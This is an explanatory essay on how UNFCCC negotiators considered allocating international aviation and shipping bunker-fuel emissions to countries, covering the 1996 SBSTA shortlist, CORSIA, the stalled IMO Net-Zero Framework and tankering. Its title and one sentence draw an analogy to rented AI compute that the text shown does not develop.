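# Allocating international aviation and shipping emissions to countries: the UNFCCC options and their use for cross-border rented compute

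## Why fuel for international journeys is in no country's total

International bunker fuel is the fuel that aircraft and ships load for journeys between countries. Burning it releases carbon dioxide, but these emissions count in no country's total under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on which international climate policy rests. Countries that report these emissions list them separately from their national totals.

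The UNFCCC secretariat's *Methodological issues* (1996) estimates that international aviation emitted about 435 million tonnes of CO2 in 1990 and international shipping about 441 million, each around 2 per cent of the world's emissions. Later in 1996 the treaty's scientific advisory body considered eight ways of dealing with these emissions and kept five for further work. Governments have adopted no rule for dividing them among countries. Similarly, when a customer in one country rents AI computing capacity located in another, it is not obvious which country should count that capacity.

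### What a bunker fuel is, and what an inventory counts

The term "bunker fuel" comes from the coal bunkers of steamships, but its statistical meaning became broader. *Allocation and control of emissions from bunker fuels* (1994), a note by the interim secretariat for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which had drafted the Convention, explains that the UN's recommendations for energy statistics applied the term to the fuel of any transport operator working partly or wholly outside a country's territory. The term covered ships, including warships and fishing vessels, and by extension aircraft, lorries and trains that cross a frontier.

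Statisticians classed all fuel delivered for international transport as bunkers and ignored what national carriers bought abroad. In theory, they should have treated fuel that a country's own carriers loaded abroad as an import, and fuel that foreign carriers loaded at home as something like an export. The UN kept both air and sea bunkers separate from national consumption, while the International Energy Agency and the EU's statistical office separated only marine bunkers and included international aviation fuel in the national accounts.

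Climate negotiators came to use the term more narrowly. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Detailed information on electricity trade and international bunker fuels* (1996) defined international bunker fuels as fuels sold to any air or marine vessel engaged in international transport. This excludes fuel for lorries and trains, as well as fuel for domestic flights and coastal voyages, whose emissions are counted in the total of the country where they take place.

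A national inventory is a country's regular account, by sector, of the greenhouse gases it emits and removes from the atmosphere. Countries compile it using guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject. The national total is the sum that counts towards a country's commitments. In the 1990s, only the Annex I Parties had the stricter kind of commitment. These are the industrialised and former Soviet-bloc states listed in the first annex to the Convention (a "Party" is a state that has joined the treaty). In the decisions of their first conference (UNFCCC, 1995), the Parties restated that only Annex I Parties had a duty to adopt national policies and measures against climate change. An Annex I country's commitments cover only the emissions in its national total. The UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation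 and maritime transport* gives this as the reason that bunker emissions, which come from fuel for international journeys, fall outside those commitments.

Emissions from most activities are easy to assign to a national inventory because each sector has a rule. The UNFCCC secretariat gave road transport and cement as examples. Road transport emissions go to the country where the vehicle takes in its fuel, so if a lorry fills up in Luxembourg and drives across France, the emissions from that fuel count in Luxembourg. Emissions from a cement works go to the country where the gas leaves the plant. Electricity is treated like cement, so a country that burns coal for power counts the emissions even if it exports the power. The guidelines did not assign emissions by tracking individual people or goods in any sector.

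### Why a flight over the sea does not fit

Suppose an airline based in Singapore flies an aircraft registered in Ireland from Los Angeles to Auckland and burns 60 tonnes of fuel on the way. At the UNFCCC secretariat's figure of 3,155 grams of CO2 per kilogram of fuel, the flight emits about 189 tonnes of CO2. The airline chose the aircraft, set the schedule and bought the fuel in the United States. Many of the passengers it brings to New Zealand may live in none of these four countries. The aircraft burns almost all of the fuel over the Pacific, outside any state's territory.

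The road rule would give the whole flight to the United States, and the cement rule would give nearly all of it to nobody.

Ships are even harder to assign to a country. The secretariat described a ship whose owner, register, management firm and crewing agency were each in a different country, and the company that owned it had owners in other countries. Charterers and sub-charterers elsewhere may be paying for the voyage. A ship can also load fuel at any convenient point in its schedule, not only where the voyage begins. Fuel can be more than half of a ship's operating costs, so the choice of where to refuel depends heavily on price.

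Governments could have counted aircraft and ship fuel in the country where it is sold, as they do with road fuel, and the sales data already existed. The difficulty was that this would have raised some countries' totals much more than others'. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's interim secretariat warned that adding bunker fuel would raise estimated CO2 emissions from fuel by over 50 per cent for some smaller countries with major harbours and airports, but only slightly for many others. A port state would also be held responsible for fuel that it sells but does not burn, in craft over which it has limited control. Every other rule assigns the emissions to someone else, who also has reason to object.

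### From the 1994 note to the 1996 options

The question arose from routine work on inventory methods. The IPCC found that national energy statistics treated bunker fuel inconsistently and asked the negotiators for guidance. The negotiators then asked the interim secretariat to write a paper on options with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. In its note of January 1994, the secretariat listed six options and warned that choosing among them meant "much more than applying methodological criteria", since many of the concerns were political and economic.

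In February 1994 the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee decided that Parties should report bunker emissions in a separate category, based on fuel sold, and should keep them out of national totals as far as possible. Its *Methodological issues* (1995) records this decision and the recommendation that the Conference of the Parties, the Convention's governing body, take up allocation later. The exclusion was provisional and came before any decision on principle, but the present reporting rules still follow it.

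In April 1995, at its first session, the Conference told two subsidiary bodies to address "the allocation and control" of bunker emissions and to report back at its second session (decision 4/CP.1). One of them was the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), whose role under a companion decision is to link scientific and technical assessments with the policy needs of the Conference. The people who speak and agree conclusions in SBSTA are government delegates, not a panel of experts. SBSTA advises the Conference, which makes the decisions.

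SBSTA asked the secretariat for an options paper, and in June 1996 the secretariat produced two, dated a day apart. In *Methodological issues* it listed eight options and put eight questions for judging them. Could the Party control the emissions allocated to it? Would the polluter pay? Was the method equitable, and did it cover all international emissions? The remaining questions were more technical, such as whether a method would work for all greenhouse gases and give a usable basis for projections. In the longer paper, *Detailed information on electricity trade and international bunker fuels*, the secretariat went through the options twice, once for aviation and once for shipping, because the two industries have different structures. There it worked with three tests:

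- the data that an option would require
- the need for methods of calculating the emissions
- the option's relation to possible control measures, such as taxes, standards and voluntary agreements

The table lists the eight options by their 1996 numbers, which differ from those of 1994. In the 1994 note, "option 1" is allocation by fuel sale. A star marks the options that the secretariat considered "less practical because of data requirements or inadequate global coverage".

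| Option | Who would count the emissions | Star | Nearest option in the 1994 note | SBSTA, December 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No country; Parties report them separately | | 2 | Kept |
| 2 | Every Party, in proportion to its national emissions | | none | Dropped |
| 3 | The country where the fuel sale takes place | | 1 | Kept |
| 4 | The country of the transporting company, of the craft's registration, or of the operator | | 3 and 4 | Kept |
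| 5 | The country of departure or destination of the craft, or the two in shares | * | none | Kept |
| 6 | The country of departure or destination of the passengers or cargo, or the two in shares | * | 5 and 6 | Kept |
| 7 | The passenger's country of origin, or the cargo owner's country | * | none | Dropped |
| 8 | The country in whose national space the craft emits | * | none | Dropped |

### The December 1996 session

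The Conference had wanted a report by its second session, in July 1996. SBSTA settled on a shortlist five months after that, at its fourth session in Geneva from 16 to 18 December. (The UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA* labels this meeting "SBSTA 5", which is a mistake: the title page of the session's own report has "Fourth session", and the chairman announced there that the fifth would follow in Bonn in February.)

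The discussion seems to have been short. Bunker fuels shared an agenda item with electricity trade, forestry and adjustments for unusually warm or cold years, and 12 Parties spoke on the item as a whole. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports daily on UN environmental talks, the United States and New Zealand wanted fewer options. Russia asked for further work with other international organisations, and Micronesia suggested a round table. The Marshall Islands, Norway, Micronesia and India would have preferred to postpone the whole item and invite comments.

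Paragraph 55 of the UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (1997) records that the body (SBSTA) separated the issues of adequate inventories, allocation and control. SBSTA chose Options 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 as the starting point for its later work on the subject. It noted that Parties could work through ICAO and IMO to control the emissions, and encouraged Parties to report aviation and marine bunkers as two separate entries.

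The paragraph says, oddly, that for Option 1 "it should be considered to recognize" that dealing with bunker fuels is partly the international community's job. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin helps to explain the wording. The draft had made Option 1, the status quo of no allocation, a "priority". Trinidad and Tobago, speaking for the Alliance of Small Island States, proposed deleting that language, the European Union objected, and the delegates settled on "considered". They otherwise dealt with the item quickly.

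The shortlist does not follow the secretariat's stars. Delegates kept Options 5 and 6, both starred, and dropped Option 2, which had no star. The UNFCCC report gives no reasons for the three deletions, so any explanation must rely on what the secretariat had written beforehand and is partly a guess.

Option 7 was probably dropped because it would be hard to apply. It would need all the journey statistics of Option 5, plus the origin of every passenger and the owner of every consignment, and cargo can change owners mid-voyage. The secretariat found no method for calculating the emissions and no precedent in the IPCC guidelines.

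*National allocation of international aviation and marine* (2000), a quantitative study by the Dutch research consultancy CE Delft, still covered all eight options, including 2 and 8, but did not consider whether each was feasible.

### Option 2: the same percentage for every country

Option 2 divides the world's bunker emissions among countries in proportion to their national totals, which exclude bunker fuel. If the world's bunker emissions are *B*, the sum of all national totals is *N*, and a given country's total is *n*, then that country receives *B* × *n*/*N*. Every country's total therefore rises by the same fraction, *B*/*N*.

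The UNFCCC secretariat estimated that allocating these emissions in proportion to national emissions would add about 2 per cent to each country's total for aviation and about 2 per cent for shipping. Before rounding, the combined addition is roughly 3.4 per cent, based on the secretariat's 1990 figures of 876 million tonnes for the two together and some 26,000 million from all sources. A country that emits 100 million tonnes would therefore add about 3.4 million, whether it had a major port or no coast.

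Of the options that allocate any emissions, this one has the data requirements that are easiest to meet. It needs one global figure and the national totals, without tracing any ships, and it allocates all the emissions. The secretariat also considered it an advantage that the emissions would keep their international character, and that governments could choose any basis for control, since a country's share would not depend on fuel sales or on the movements of ships or aircraft.

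Because Option 2 allocates bunker emissions in proportion to national emissions, it also gives a country little reason to cut aviation emissions on its own. Take a country with 1 per cent of the world's national emissions. If it persuades the airlines at its airports to burn less fuel and so saves a million tonnes of CO2, its own allocation falls by only 10,000 tonnes, because the rest of the saving is spread across other countries. If it instead saves a million tonnes at home by closing a coal-fired power station, its bunker allocation falls by more than 30,000 tonnes, even though its flights are unchanged. Only joint measures on bunker fuel are therefore worth a government's while, which is presumably why the secretariat wrote that Option 2 might create an incentive for international control.

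The secretariat objected that, for shipping, Option 2 could distort the inventories of land-locked countries and of small countries with sizeable sea ports. A land-locked state would be assigned ship emissions in proportion to its emissions from sources such as power stations and factories. A small state with a very large port would receive only a small share if its national total was small, however many ships refuelled there. This is hard to reconcile with the polluter-pays principle, and it may well be why the option was dropped. Another weakness is that any share assigned to countries outside Annex I would be added to national totals that carried no comparable commitment under the Convention.

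### Option 8: only what a craft emits in national space

Under Option 8, each country would count what aircraft emit in its airspace and what ships emit in its waters, just as it counts emissions from cement made on its territory. The secretariat acknowledged that this approach had precedent in other sectors. It noted that the calculation would require matching fuel consumption to routes, and would be more accurate if the type of aircraft or ship were also known.

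The problem is that little of a long journey takes place in any country's national space. The secretariat did not define "national space", but if it means the territorial sea, which extends at most 12 nautical miles from the coast under the law of the sea, a ship on a direct ocean crossing of 5,000 nautical miles spends about 24 of them in national waters, 12 at each end. At a steady rate of fuel use, the two countries would share about half of one per cent of the emissions, and the rest would be allocated to no country. More of the emissions from flights over land would be allocated, but a country beneath a busy air corridor would be assigned emissions from aircraft that never land there and carry people who have no business with it, which many governments would find strange.

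The secretariat had set out to avoid incomplete coverage and double counting. Option 8 was the only one of the eight options that it described as "not seen as a feasible option" for both aviation and shipping, because so many of the emissions occur in or above international waters.

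## No allocation: reporting the emissions separately

Under Option 1, countries report bunker emissions separately, based on fuel sold, and leave them out of their national totals. They already did this in 1996 and still do.

The current rule is paragraph 53 of the annex to UNFCCC decision 18/CMA.1, part of the reporting rules that governments agreed in 2018 under the Paris Agreement. Each Party should report aviation and marine bunkers as two separate entries and make every effort to follow the IPCC's method for separating domestic from international fuel. The rule applies to all Parties, not only those in Annex I. Its wording is weaker than in many of the neighbouring paragraphs, which use "shall" where this one uses "should". It also applies only "if disaggregated data are available", so a country that cannot split its fuel data breaks no firm duty.

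The split between domestic and international fuel determines how much of a country's aviation counts toward its national total. Suppose airlines buy 2 million tonnes of jet fuel in a country in one year and burn a quarter of it on domestic flights. At 3,155 grams of CO2 per kilogram of fuel, the domestic flights add about 1.6 million tonnes of CO2 to the national total, and the other 4.7 million tonnes go into the separate entry. If the country's statisticians then reclassify another 100,000 tonnes of the fuel as international, the national total falls by about 316,000 tonnes, although actual emissions are unchanged. The GHG Management Institute tells inventory compilers that the tables include a box for explaining how the country separated the two.

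In early reports, only seven Annex I Parties gave separate figures for aviation bunkers in 1990, and some of these fitted badly with other statistics. In the annexes to UNFCCC (1996), Italy's figure for international aviation in 1990 is about 4.0 million tonnes of CO2, while fuel deliveries recorded by the International Energy Agency imply 7.3 million for 1992. Two years of growth is unlikely to explain the gap. Estimates of the world's marine bunker fuel in 1990 ranged from nearly 100 million tonnes, in UN statistics that lacked China and Russia, to 150 million.

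### The latest global figures

The most recent figures in a national inventory may be two years old when the country submits it, or three years old for developing countries that need the extra time. For aviation, ICAO now collects its own data. ICAO (2025) reported that international flights emitted about 597 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, which was 12.6 per cent more than in 2023 and 37 per cent more than the UNFCCC secretariat's estimate for 1990.

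Shipping produces around 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. This share covers shipping as an industry and all greenhouse gases, so it is not directly comparable with the 2 per cent for 1990, which covered only CO2 from international voyages.

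IMO also publishes the carbon intensity of shipping, meaning emissions per unit of transport. In 2025 it was 33.1 per cent lower than in 2008. However, emissions can rise while intensity falls. If ships provided 50 per cent more transport in 2025 than in 2008, their emissions would have been about the same in both years.

### Who answers for emissions that belong to nobody

In 1996, the UNFCCC secretariat pointed out that even without allocation (Option 1), governments would still have to consider the emissions under Article 4.2 of the Convention, which requires industrialised countries to adopt climate policies. Someone would have to decide how far to control the emissions, and by what means. ICAO and IMO might help, but neither is a Party to the Convention. The secretariat therefore noted that Parties would also have to consider who had final responsibility for control.

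A country with a commitment under a climate treaty must report on it to the other Parties. ICAO and IMO have no such commitments. They also have little direct power over companies, since IMO's conventions have legal force only where member states grant it.

Governments have not really settled the question. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required Annex I Parties to limit bunker emissions by working through ICAO and IMO. This left the duty with those Parties but moved decisions to bodies where many other states also vote. Both agencies send a submission to each SBSTA session, most recently for June 2026, according to the UNFCCC. Climate Action Network complained in *The emissions that Paris forgot* (2022) that delegates had failed since 2018 to agree even on the standard wording that welcomes the two agencies' reports.

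The agencies have placed the obligations on companies, or propose to. An airline or a ship has to meet a rule that is the same across the sector, and governments enforce it.

### Aviation: the CORSIA offsetting scheme

ICAO's member states adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) in 2016. The scheme requires airlines to pay for emission cuts elsewhere to compensate for the sector's emissions above a baseline, but it does not cap what they emit. Airlines buy emissions units and cancel them so that nobody else can use them. Each unit represents one tonne of CO2 that a project, such as one that protects a forest, has kept out of the air or removed from it. Airlines can also reduce the number of units they must cancel by using approved lower-carbon fuels.

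The baseline is 85 per cent of 2019 emissions. GreenAir News explains that only routes between two participating states count, so a flight to or from a country outside the scheme creates no obligation, whichever airline operates it.

Each year ICAO calculates a "Sector's Growth Factor", the share of emissions on the covered routes that is above the baseline. The factor is (*E* − *B*)/*E*, where *E* is the year's emissions on those routes and *B* is their baseline. The table gives the figures for 2024. The covered emissions and the baseline come from the official calculation by ICAO (2025), and the 2019 level and the amount to offset are calculated from them.

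| International aviation | Million tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|
| All routes, 2024 | 597 |
| Covered routes, 2024 (*E*) | 361.2 |
| The same routes, 2019 | 359.4 |
| Baseline, 85 per cent of the 2019 level (*B*) | 305.5 |
| Amount to offset for 2024 (*E* − *B*) | 55.6 |

The factor for 2024 is therefore 55.6/361.2, or about 15.4 per cent. Despite its name, it reflects little growth so far, because emissions on the covered routes were only 1.7 million tonnes higher in 2024 than in 2019. Nearly all of the obligation comes from setting the baseline at 85 per cent of the 2019 level instead of 100 per cent.

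Governments multiply each airline's emissions on covered routes by this factor (the section on operators covers how CORSIA links an airline to a government). An airline that emitted 2 million tonnes on these routes in 2024 must offset about 308,000 tonnes, whether it has doubled in size since 2019 or shrunk by a fifth.

This weakens the incentive to save fuel, for much the same reason as under Option 2. If the airline had emitted 100,000 tonnes less in 2024, the sector would have had 100,000 tonnes less to offset, but the airline's own obligation would have fallen by only about 16,000 tonnes. The rest of the reduction would have gone to other airlines through a slightly lower factor. The airline would also have spent less on fuel, but that incentive exists without CORSIA.

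### Phases and results

CORSIA began with a pilot phase from 2021 to 2023. Airlines had nothing to offset for those years because the factor used to calculate their offsets was first above zero for 2024, according to ICAO (2025). The first phase runs from 2024 to 2026, and states join it voluntarily. AIN's *ICAO urges greater member state CORSIA co-operation* (2026) reports that a mandatory phase from 2027 to 2035 will cover almost all international flights between ICAO members.

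ICAO (2025) counted 129 participating states in 2025 and expected 130 from January 2026, of which 56 are small island states, least developed countries or landlocked developing countries. The covered routes still produced only about 60 per cent of international aviation's emissions in 2024, and the 55.6 million tonnes to offset were about 9 per cent of the sector's total.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, expects that airlines will have to offset between 169.5 and 214.8 million tonnes over the three years of the first phase. ATC News' *CORSIA* (2026) reprinted the estimate in October. If emissions stayed at their 2024 level for all three years, that would be between 9 and 12 per cent of the three-year total. Airlines have until January 2028 to cancel the units, and IATA sees "a significant supply challenge" in finding enough of them. IATA's *Climate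 Policy Must Enable the Transition, Not Complicate It* describes the markets for carbon credits and sustainable aviation fuel as still in their infancy.

On CORSIA's tenth anniversary, IATA said the scheme would have mitigated about 200 million tonnes of CO2 by the end of 2026, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026). That figure lies within IATA's range for what airlines must offset in the first phase, so it seems to describe an obligation that airlines have until 2028 to meet rather than a cut already made.

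Offsets also bring national totals back into an arrangement meant to avoid them. Suppose a country with emissions of 100 million tonnes hosts projects that cut 1 million, and sells the units to airlines. Its inventory now shows 99 million. If the country counts the cut towards its own target and the airlines count it against their flights, the same cut is counted twice. Carbon Market Watch (2017), a campaign group, argued that the host country must adjust its accounts to avoid this, which here means adding the million tonnes back, while the country where the flight began has nothing to adjust.

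### Shipping: the 2023 strategy and the Net-Zero Framework

In 2023, IMO's members agreed on their main climate goal of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. Their previous goal was a 50 per cent cut by 2050. To reach the new goal, they negotiated the Net-Zero Framework, a set of amendments to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships.

The framework would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of a ship's fuel, meaning the emissions per unit of energy. It would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tons, according to Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025). It would set two limits for 2028 to 2035, a looser "Base Target" and a stricter "Direct Compliance Target". A ship that missed either would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on which limit it missed.

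Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026) reports that the proposed price for missing the Base Target was 380 dollars per tonne of CO2. If a ship emitted 10,000 tonnes in a year and the Base Target allowed 9,500 for the same amount of energy, the charge would be 190,000 dollars for the excess 500 tonnes, plus a charge for the gap between the two limits. The money would go into a fund. When the final negotiations opened, IMO said the fund would encourage the use of fuels with zero or near-zero emissions. The fund would also help developing countries.

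None of this requires assigning voyages to countries, because a ship's obligation depends on the fuel it burns, not on its owner's nationality or its ports of call.

IMO's environment committee approved the draft amendments in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, and they were to enter into force in March 2027. The amendments still had to be adopted, but in October 2025, with the United States and Saudi Arabia leading the opposition, members adjourned the adoption session for a year.

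At the committee's next meeting, in spring 2026, nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework. They set up a working group and provisionally scheduled the adjourned session to resume on 4 December (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus*, 2026). The working group finished in late November without an agreed text. Most of the states that spoke there still supported a central fund, payments for clean fuels and the two limits, according to a University College London summary in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

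The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not resume the adjourned session. It produced a three-page outline for a new package, with no legal text. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that backed the measures. Some large flag states, the countries where many ships are registered, also opposed the measures.

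The outline is weaker than the 2025 framework, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains. It replaces the two limits with a single one that would split in two at a date still to be negotiated. The levels of the limits are open to negotiation again. Companies whose ships miss their limit could invest in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. A delegate told Carbon Brief that companies would then choose mostly profitable projects, and that small island states would be the last to benefit.

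Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, and ships would have to comply from January 2030. Members will negotiate the new text in spring 2027, with a one-day committee session on 8 April. They could reopen the adjourned session on 15 October 2027, according to the IMO statement in The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. As of December 2026, IMO has a goal for 2050 but has not adopted an emissions price or a fuel intensity limit to reach it.

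### The agencies' defence and their critics

Option 1 has been most successful in measurement. In 1996 the secretariat had separate aviation figures from seven countries. According to Uniting Aviation's *Airlines are about to receive their first carbon offsetting requirements*, 128 states sent ICAO data for 2024 covering 99 per cent of emissions, and ICAO estimated the figures for ten more. In its June 2025 submission to SBSTA, ICAO (2025) cited this near-complete reporting and the steady growth in participation as evidence that CORSIA was on track.

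A sector-wide rule can also treat competitors alike. Two airlines on the same covered route have to offset the same percentage of their emissions, wherever they are based or buy their fuel, so neither gains by moving. IATA calls this a level playing field. The secretary general of the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade association, made a similar argument in Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026), saying that only a single set of IMO rules would give companies the certainty to invest in new fuels. He also wanted those rules to replace unilateral carbon prices, so that ships would not pay several times for the same emissions.

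The critics' oldest complaint is that action has been slow. Transport & Environment, a European campaign group, reported in *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol* that neither agency had agreed a binding measure in almost 12 years of studies and discussions. ICAO has since adopted CORSIA, which binds airlines on the routes it covers. But the first emissions that airlines have to offset are those of 2024, 28 years after SBSTA drew up its shortlist.

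Critics also object that the measures are too weak. Climate Action Network said in 2022 that the measures would allow absolute emissions to grow beyond 2030. The objection still holds for aviation, because CORSIA lets airlines emit more if they buy enough emissions units. The IMO adopted a stronger goal for shipping in 2023, which would partly meet the objection if members adopted rules to enforce it.

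IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the latest delay, arguing that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could have made it harder to write the guidelines and put the rules into practice. This argument has some merit, since IMO depends on its members to apply what they adopt. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) argues against delay because every year without the rule, shipowners order more vessels that will burn fossil fuels for decades, and countries searching for consensus may trade away what they agreed in 2025. Tonga feared that the delay had only moved the main disputes to the next session.

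The delay also shows a weakness of Option 1. When governments fail to agree on a rule for the whole sector, no country's national total rises or its target becomes harder to meet, even if that country blocked the rule. Allocation would change that, at least for countries with targets that cover their whole economy. It is less certain that allocation would also cut emissions, because a government can be responsible for a ship's fuel and still have little influence over the ship.

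Some governments act alone under Option 1. *Climate change mitigation in the aviation sector*, an academic survey of national and international measures, concludes that ICAO's initiatives are only part of the mitigation effort, "and perhaps not the main part". States also use carbon prices, efficiency standards and rules on renewable fuel. The European Union's emissions trading system requires companies to have an allowance for each tonne they emit, and the EU is now considering whether to extend it to flights to destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. IATA wants the EU to support CORSIA as the global framework instead. Without an agreement on how the two schemes interact, an airline flying from Frankfurt to Istanbul might have to pay under both for the same fuel.

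## Allocation to the country where the fuel is sold

Option 3 uses the same fuel sales figures as Option 1, but the country where the aircraft or ship refuels would add the emissions to its national total and count them towards its commitments.

### From fuel deliveries to a national total

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fuel suppliers report how much fuel they delivered to aircraft and ships in the country during the year.
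2. Statisticians divide the deliveries between domestic and international journeys.
3. They multiply the international fuel by an emission factor. The UNFCCC secretariat's 1996 figures are 3,155 grams of CO2 per kilogram for aviation fuel and about 3,150 grams for marine fuel.
4. They add the result to the national total.

Suppose suppliers in a country deliver 3 million tonnes of jet fuel, of which 2.4 million go to international flights, and 1 million tonnes of marine fuel, of which 0.9 million go to international voyages. The international flights produce about 7.6 million tonnes of CO2 and the voyages about 2.8 million, so the country's total rises by 10.4 million tonnes. The remaining fuel produces 2.2 million tonnes, which the country already counts.

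The second step matters much less than under Option 1 because domestic and international fuel both count. The total in this example includes 12.6 million tonnes from aircraft and ships, however statisticians divide the fuel between the two categories.

This would have removed at least one large error from the early data. A table in the UNFCCC secretariat's 1996 note, based on fuel deliveries, lists 43.9 million tonnes of CO2 from Russia's international aviation in 1992. Another table in the same note, based on flight schedules, estimates that airlines loaded 1.72 million tonnes of fuel in Russia in 1993, which would produce only 5.4 million tonnes of CO2. The first figure probably includes many domestic flights.

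This is the easiest to calculate of the retained options that assign emissions to countries. Sales data for marine fuel are generally available, and nobody has to find out where the ship went, who owned it or what it carried. But the lack of detail makes the data less useful for policy. For example, a fuel receipt does not show whether the aircraft was old or new, although the secretariat hoped that airlines might eventually help break the figures down by aircraft type.

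In practice, the country where fuel is "sold" is the country where it is delivered, because energy statistics record deliveries. The seller may be based elsewhere, since shipping companies rarely buy fuel directly from a refinery and instead buy it through traders, brokers and suppliers. If a trader in Geneva sold fuel that a barge delivered to a ship in Antwerp, Belgium would count the emissions rather than Switzerland.

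New fuels complicate the emission factor. Producers can make synthetic jet fuel from hydrogen and CO2 captured from the air, so burning it returns that CO2 to the air. The Climate Change Committee, the UK's official climate adviser, points out in *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025) that international reporting guidelines are unclear about who may claim the saving when a country imports such fuel. The committee avoided the problem in its analysis by assuming that the UK would make its synthetic fuel at home.

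### Why road fuel is an imperfect precedent

The UNFCCC secretariat saw a precedent for Option 3 in road transport, whose emissions also count toward the country where the fuel is sold. It added that road transport differs from international aviation and shipping in the number of vehicles and in how decisions are made.

It did not elaborate, but the difference seems important. Most motorists fill up near home, because a long detour for cheaper petrol costs more than it saves. Sales are therefore a fair guide to where people drive, except in places such as Luxembourg. A large ship can load enough fuel for several voyages, and oil prices vary considerably between ports and even within one, so a shipping company has good reason to compare prices along the whole route before it buys.

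### A few ports sell much of the fuel

As a result, marine fuel sales are concentrated in a few places. The table shows the six countries that were among the five largest suppliers of either main marine fuel in 1993. The figures come from UN statistics that the UNFCCC secretariat reproduced.

| Country | Share of world fuel oil supply, 1993 (%) | Share of world gas oil supply, 1993 (%) |
|---|---|---|
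| United States | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| Netherlands | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Singapore | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| Japan | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6.4 | 20.3 |
| United Kingdom | 1.6 | 6.0 |

The United States, the Netherlands and Singapore together supplied nearly 44 per cent of the fuel oil. Gibraltar supplied 1 per cent, the same as Brazil.

These shares have little to do with how much each country trades. In the secretariat's figures for 1992, marine fuel delivered in the Netherlands produced 33.1 million tonnes of CO2, compared with 27.1 million for Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom combined, of which Germany accounted for 5.1 million. Many of the ships that refuel in Rotterdam carry goods for customers elsewhere in Europe, but under Option 3 the Netherlands would count the emissions from all the fuel they load there.

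Another difficulty in 1996 was that no Party would have counted the emissions from fuel sold in Singapore, Hong Kong or Gibraltar. The three had supplied 13 per cent of the fuel oil in 1993, and the secretariat's table lists them as non-Parties to the Convention.

Singapore has since become the world's largest bunkering hub, according to Baird Maritime's *Singapore marine fuel sales hit record highs in 2025 on resilient trade*. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore reported in *Singapore Posts Record Port Performance in 2025 and Develops Future Readiness* that fuel sales there rose from 54.92 million tonnes in 2024 to 56.77 million in 2025. At 3.15 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of fuel, the 2025 sales would produce about 179 million tonnes of CO2. Sales of alternative fuels are growing, so this is a slight overestimate if some of the fuel was lower-carbon.

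For comparison, global shipping emitted 911 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent greenhouse gases in 2023, according to ICCT (2025), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The two figures cover different years and gases, but they suggest that Singapore sells about a fifth of the fuel that the world's ships burn.

Under Option 3, the growth in sales alone between 2024 and 2025 would have added about 5.8 million tonnes to Singapore's national total. Its government could do little about this except discourage ships from refuelling there. It does not decide, for example, how fast the ships travel, and the UNFCCC secretariat noted that a 25 per cent increase in speed can double a ship's fuel consumption.

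### Tankering: moving the sale without cutting the emissions

If a port state discourages refuelling, for example with a tax, ships can load more fuel elsewhere. Loading more fuel than the next leg needs, usually because it is cheaper at that stop, is called tankering. The UNFCCC secretariat warned that ships and aircraft could avoid taxes this way, and that aircraft could also change their routes. It suggested that governments might need to consider such taxes at international level.

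Suppose a ship sails back and forth between country A and country B. It burns 1,000 tonnes of fuel in each direction and loads 1,000 tonnes at each port, at the same price. Country A then introduces a tax of 50 dollars per tonne of CO2, which adds 157.50 dollars to the price of a tonne of fuel. The ship can avoid the tax by loading all 2,000 tonnes in country B, which saves 157,500 dollars per round trip. Country A then collects no tax from the ship and is allocated none of its emissions. The ship emits as much as before, apart from the small effect of carrying the extra fuel.

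For aircraft the extra weight matters more, because an aircraft burns fuel to carry fuel. Let *k* be the fraction of the extra fuel that it burns on the way just by carrying it. To land in country A with one spare tonne, it must load 1/(1 − *k*) extra tonnes in country B. If a tonne costs *p*<sub>A</sub> in country A and *p*<sub>B</sub> in country B, tankering saves money when

*p*<sub>B</sub>/(1 − *k*) < *p*<sub>A</sub>

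On a short flight *k* might be 3 per cent. If fuel costs 800 dollars per tonne in country B, tankering pays once the price in country A is above about 825 dollars. A tax of 8 dollars per tonne of CO2 would be enough to cause that difference. On a long flight *k* might be 30 per cent, and the tax would have to be about 109 dollars. This fits the secretariat's observation that aircraft on long-haul flights usually load only enough fuel to reach the next airport, while those on shorter flights may carry enough for several stops.

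The next table gives the emissions that Option 3 would allocate for one round trip by the ship and by an aircraft. The aircraft needs 5 tonnes of fuel in each direction on a short route, with *k* at 3 per cent.

| Tonnes of CO2 | Ship, before the tax | Ship, after the tax | Aircraft, before the tax | Aircraft, after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (has the tax) | 3,150 | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |
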